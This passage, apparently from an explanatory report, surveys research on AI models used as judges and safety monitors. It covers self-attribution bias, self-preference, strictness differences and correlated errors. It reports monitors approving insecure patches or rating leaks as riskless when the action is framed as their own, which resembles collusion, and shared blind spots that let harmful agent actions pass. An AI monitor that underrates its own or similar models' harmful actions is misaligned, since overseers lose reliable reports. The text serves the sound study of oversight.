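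*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) benchmarks models that review proposed code changes for defects. The best model, Claude Opus 5, flagged the file with the defect in 91.9% of cases but diagnosed the defect correctly in only 75%.

Monitors rate the risk of an action that an agent proposes or has just taken, such as forwarding an email. A high rating can block the action or alert a person.

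The three biases can arise in these tasks as follows:

| Task | Position bias | Verbosity bias | Bias toward own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two chat answers | Yes | Yes | If the judge wrote one of them |
| Grading a safety test | Only through the order of criteria or score levels | If a long reply looks more careful | If the judge grades itself or its own family |
| Reviewing code | Only if the reviewer compares two versions | Through comments and explanations | If a coding agent reviews its own changes |
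| Checking an agent's action | Only through the order of criteria or score levels | Through the agent's stated reasons | If the agent and the monitor are the same model |

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests for such effects in code judging by changing only what surrounds the code, for example by attaching a long note that justifies one of two identical programs.

When judges compare anonymous code, apparent favoritism may mostly be a preference for documented code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's on about 64% of the same items. But when Claude Haiku had written neither version and only one contained a built-in description, it chose that one 76% of the time. After the researchers standardized the code's style, no judge significantly favored its own code.

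Safety graders can also be too lenient without favoring anyone. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges often detect a violation when they check a reply against a single rule but miss it when that rule is part of a longer list. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a reply encouraging a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin when it checked a rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the full set of rules, which included that one. For every model they tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

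### Self-attribution bias

Coding agents often review their own changes, and some safety systems ask a model to rate its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own. The action itself stays the same, so its quality and style cannot explain the difference.

The researchers compared three ways of presenting an action. In the baseline, a user shows it to the model in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produces the action and rates it in one reply. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appears in an earlier reply by the model, and the user then asks for a rating.

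Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated the correctness and security of patches for real software problems, the risk of computer actions such as responding to suspicious emails, and the risk of actions that leaked confidential documents.

To assess correctness, Khullar and colleagues used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. It fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. Ratings increased mainly for faulty patches, where an accurate review matters most.

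In one security test, monitors were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as their own. In the document tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such extreme changes were rare, but five to ten times as common as changes in the opposite direction. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

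Naming the author had little effect. In the baseline format, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. This roughly matches the small effect of labels in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. Placing an action in the model's own part of the conversation had a much larger effect.

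### Why tests on other models' work miss it

The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had actually written. When a model rated another model's patch in the same self-attributing formats, the shift was usually small or absent. For example, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats when Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5.

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from people or other models, so they would see the 0.99. Suppose a monitor blocks every action it rates 6 or higher for risk, and it catches 95 of 100 dangerous actions in such a test. If it rates its own actions two points lower, it will no longer block those it would otherwise have rated 6 or 7. If there are 20 of these, it will catch 75 of 100 instead of 95, and the test would not have predicted the drop.

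The AUROC comparison has a weakness. The lower figures appear to come from GPT-5 rating its own patches, so the monitor changed as well as its relationship to the author. Better evidence comes from pairing every monitor with every author, and the shifts in that test were largest when both were the same model.

Some ratings also shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios that none of the tested models had produced, so the bias is not limited to a model's own work. The results for essays are unclear. Khullar and colleagues write that shifts in a model's own favor were more common, but they label seven of the ten models in their table as more critical of essays attributed to themselves.

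Anthropic's favoritism tests, described earlier, only name an author and use another model's transcripts. Khullar and colleagues found the least bias under these conditions, so a good result on the tests is weak evidence about a model that reviews its own actions in the same conversation.

The remedy is to copy the action and the relevant history into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more computation, because the monitor can't reuse what was already computed for the agent's conversation. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reviewing in a fresh session worked better than reviewing twice in the session that had produced the work, which supports the remedy. But the two kinds of review also differed in language, which may explain some of the improvement.

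Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown. They think deliberate collusion is very unlikely to explain the effect in these models, but the result resembles collusion because the monitor fails to report the model's own bad actions.

### Tests that found little favoritism

Petrova and Burden published their safety test in February 2026. To find out whether Claude was a fair judge of Claude models, they had three judges from different companies score about 450 of the same transcripts:

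| Judge | Average score (1–5) | Extra points for Claude models over other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.06 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.15 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.43 | 0.39 |

All three judges gave Claude models higher scores, by similar amounts. Claude's favoritism toward Claude models was only 0.01 points after adjustment for how each judge used the scale.

That figure is less precise than it looks. If the transcripts were spread evenly over the 24 models, only about 56 came from Claude models. Given how closely the judges' scores correlated, the margin of error would be roughly a quarter of a point. The test therefore makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

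Judges differed much more in strictness than in favoritism. GPT-5.2 scored the same transcripts 0.63 points lower than Claude did, so switching judges could change many more results than favoritism would. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found the same pattern when three AI agents reviewed their own and each other's research papers. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by an average of 2.8 points. Kimi Code, the most lenient, gave its own papers 5.0, lower than the 6.2 it gave Claude Code's and the 5.7 it gave Codex's.

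A monitor built on the same base model as an agent may understand that agent best, but it may also share the agent's values and blind spots. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) tested this concern by having models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favored stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Being from the same family also didn't help a judge recognize the character of the model that wrote a story. These results may not apply to monitors, because stories are very different from risky actions.

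Separate scores can also miss a preference that rankings reveal, as the medical study by Ansari and colleagues showed. The 0.01-point result in the February test therefore doesn't rule out self-preference in direct comparisons.

An overseer must also find the right faults. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 transcripts, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. But the people and Claude rarely marked the same bad behaviors. The F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of choices match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap, was 0.69 for good behaviors and 0.11 for bad ones. Claude may therefore be reasonably good at scoring how well a model behaved, but its list of faults is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

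### Errors that judges share

Tests for favoritism compare judges with one another, so if every judge overlooks the same fault, none of them looks biased. This happened in the code review benchmark, in one task involving Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. Every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behavior, which the code didn't implement.

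Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It is called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement", and has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If they actually agree on 78% of questions, CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.37.

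Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41%.

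Shared mistakes, discussed earlier as a cause of self-preference, can explain this without any favoritism. The researchers caution that they have shown only a correlation.

They also compared 130 models on two benchmarks and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more similar, even when the models came from different developers. If this trend continues, models' mistakes will become more alike as automated oversight becomes more common.

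*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same trend. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for a shared developer. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is a problem for anyone who wants a weaker model to oversee a stronger one. However, a real judge may do better than this method suggests, because it can read the reasoning behind an answer.

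Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Using a judge from another company may not help much, since errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

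Mistakes in the reference labels could account for much of this. If a label is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it, and the analysis will count this as a shared error. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a real mistake on another 4% of pairs. The judges would appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping some labels at random hardly changed their results, but they tested this on much weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber the faulty labels. Faulty labels could also explain the apparent trend with capability, because they account for a larger share of recorded errors as models improve.

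*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading of the rubric or disagreement among the human raters.

Choosing dissimilar models as overseers helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well their replies to the same prompts compress together. Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on each of the ten benchmarks, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

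### Are measured and corrected judges good enough?

The case for relying on model judges is that imperfect oversight can still be useful. A reviewer that finds three quarters of the defects in new code prevents many failures, and people can't read everything that agents do. Developers can also reduce the known biases by starting a new conversation for each review, choosing a judge from another model family and checking its strictness against human ratings.

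Even a weak overseer can improve a stronger model. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had first learned the task. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy, 4.1 points below the smaller models, and overtook them by gaining 7.4 points on average. The gains were greatest when the two models made different mistakes.

The objection is that a low average bias doesn't protect against faults that both the agent and its overseer miss. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. One monitor misses 10 of the harmful actions. Another has the same blind spots as the agent and misses 55, so 45 more harmful actions get through. If the second monitor gives those 45 actions a safety score of 5 instead of 1, its average score rises by only 0.018 points, which a test like the one from February could not detect.

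More capable judges can share fewer errors even when their errors are more strongly correlated. The five weaker judges that Hossain and colleagues tested with the same pairwise prompt were wrong 34% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20, so two of them were wrong together on about 16% of pairs. Two of the leading models were wrong together on only about 5%. However, a second leading model would have caught only about 40% of the first one's errors, while a second weak judge would have caught 53% of the errors made by the first weak judge.

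Whether a judge is good enough depends on how many real faults it misses, and measuring that requires evidence that doesn't come from the judges. For code, developers can use defects that tests or users found later. They can also have reviewers collect better evidence, for example by running the code. In the code review benchmark, agents mostly read the code and ran it in only about 8% of their steps. Running the faulty Selenium condition could have shown that it didn't do what the comment said.

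A judge's miss rate is much harder to measure when people can't check the work, as with a long research project beyond their expertise. Developers can plant faults and count how many the judge finds, but this tests only for faults that someone already knew to look for. Agreement between several models adds little reassurance, because they may all miss the same faults.
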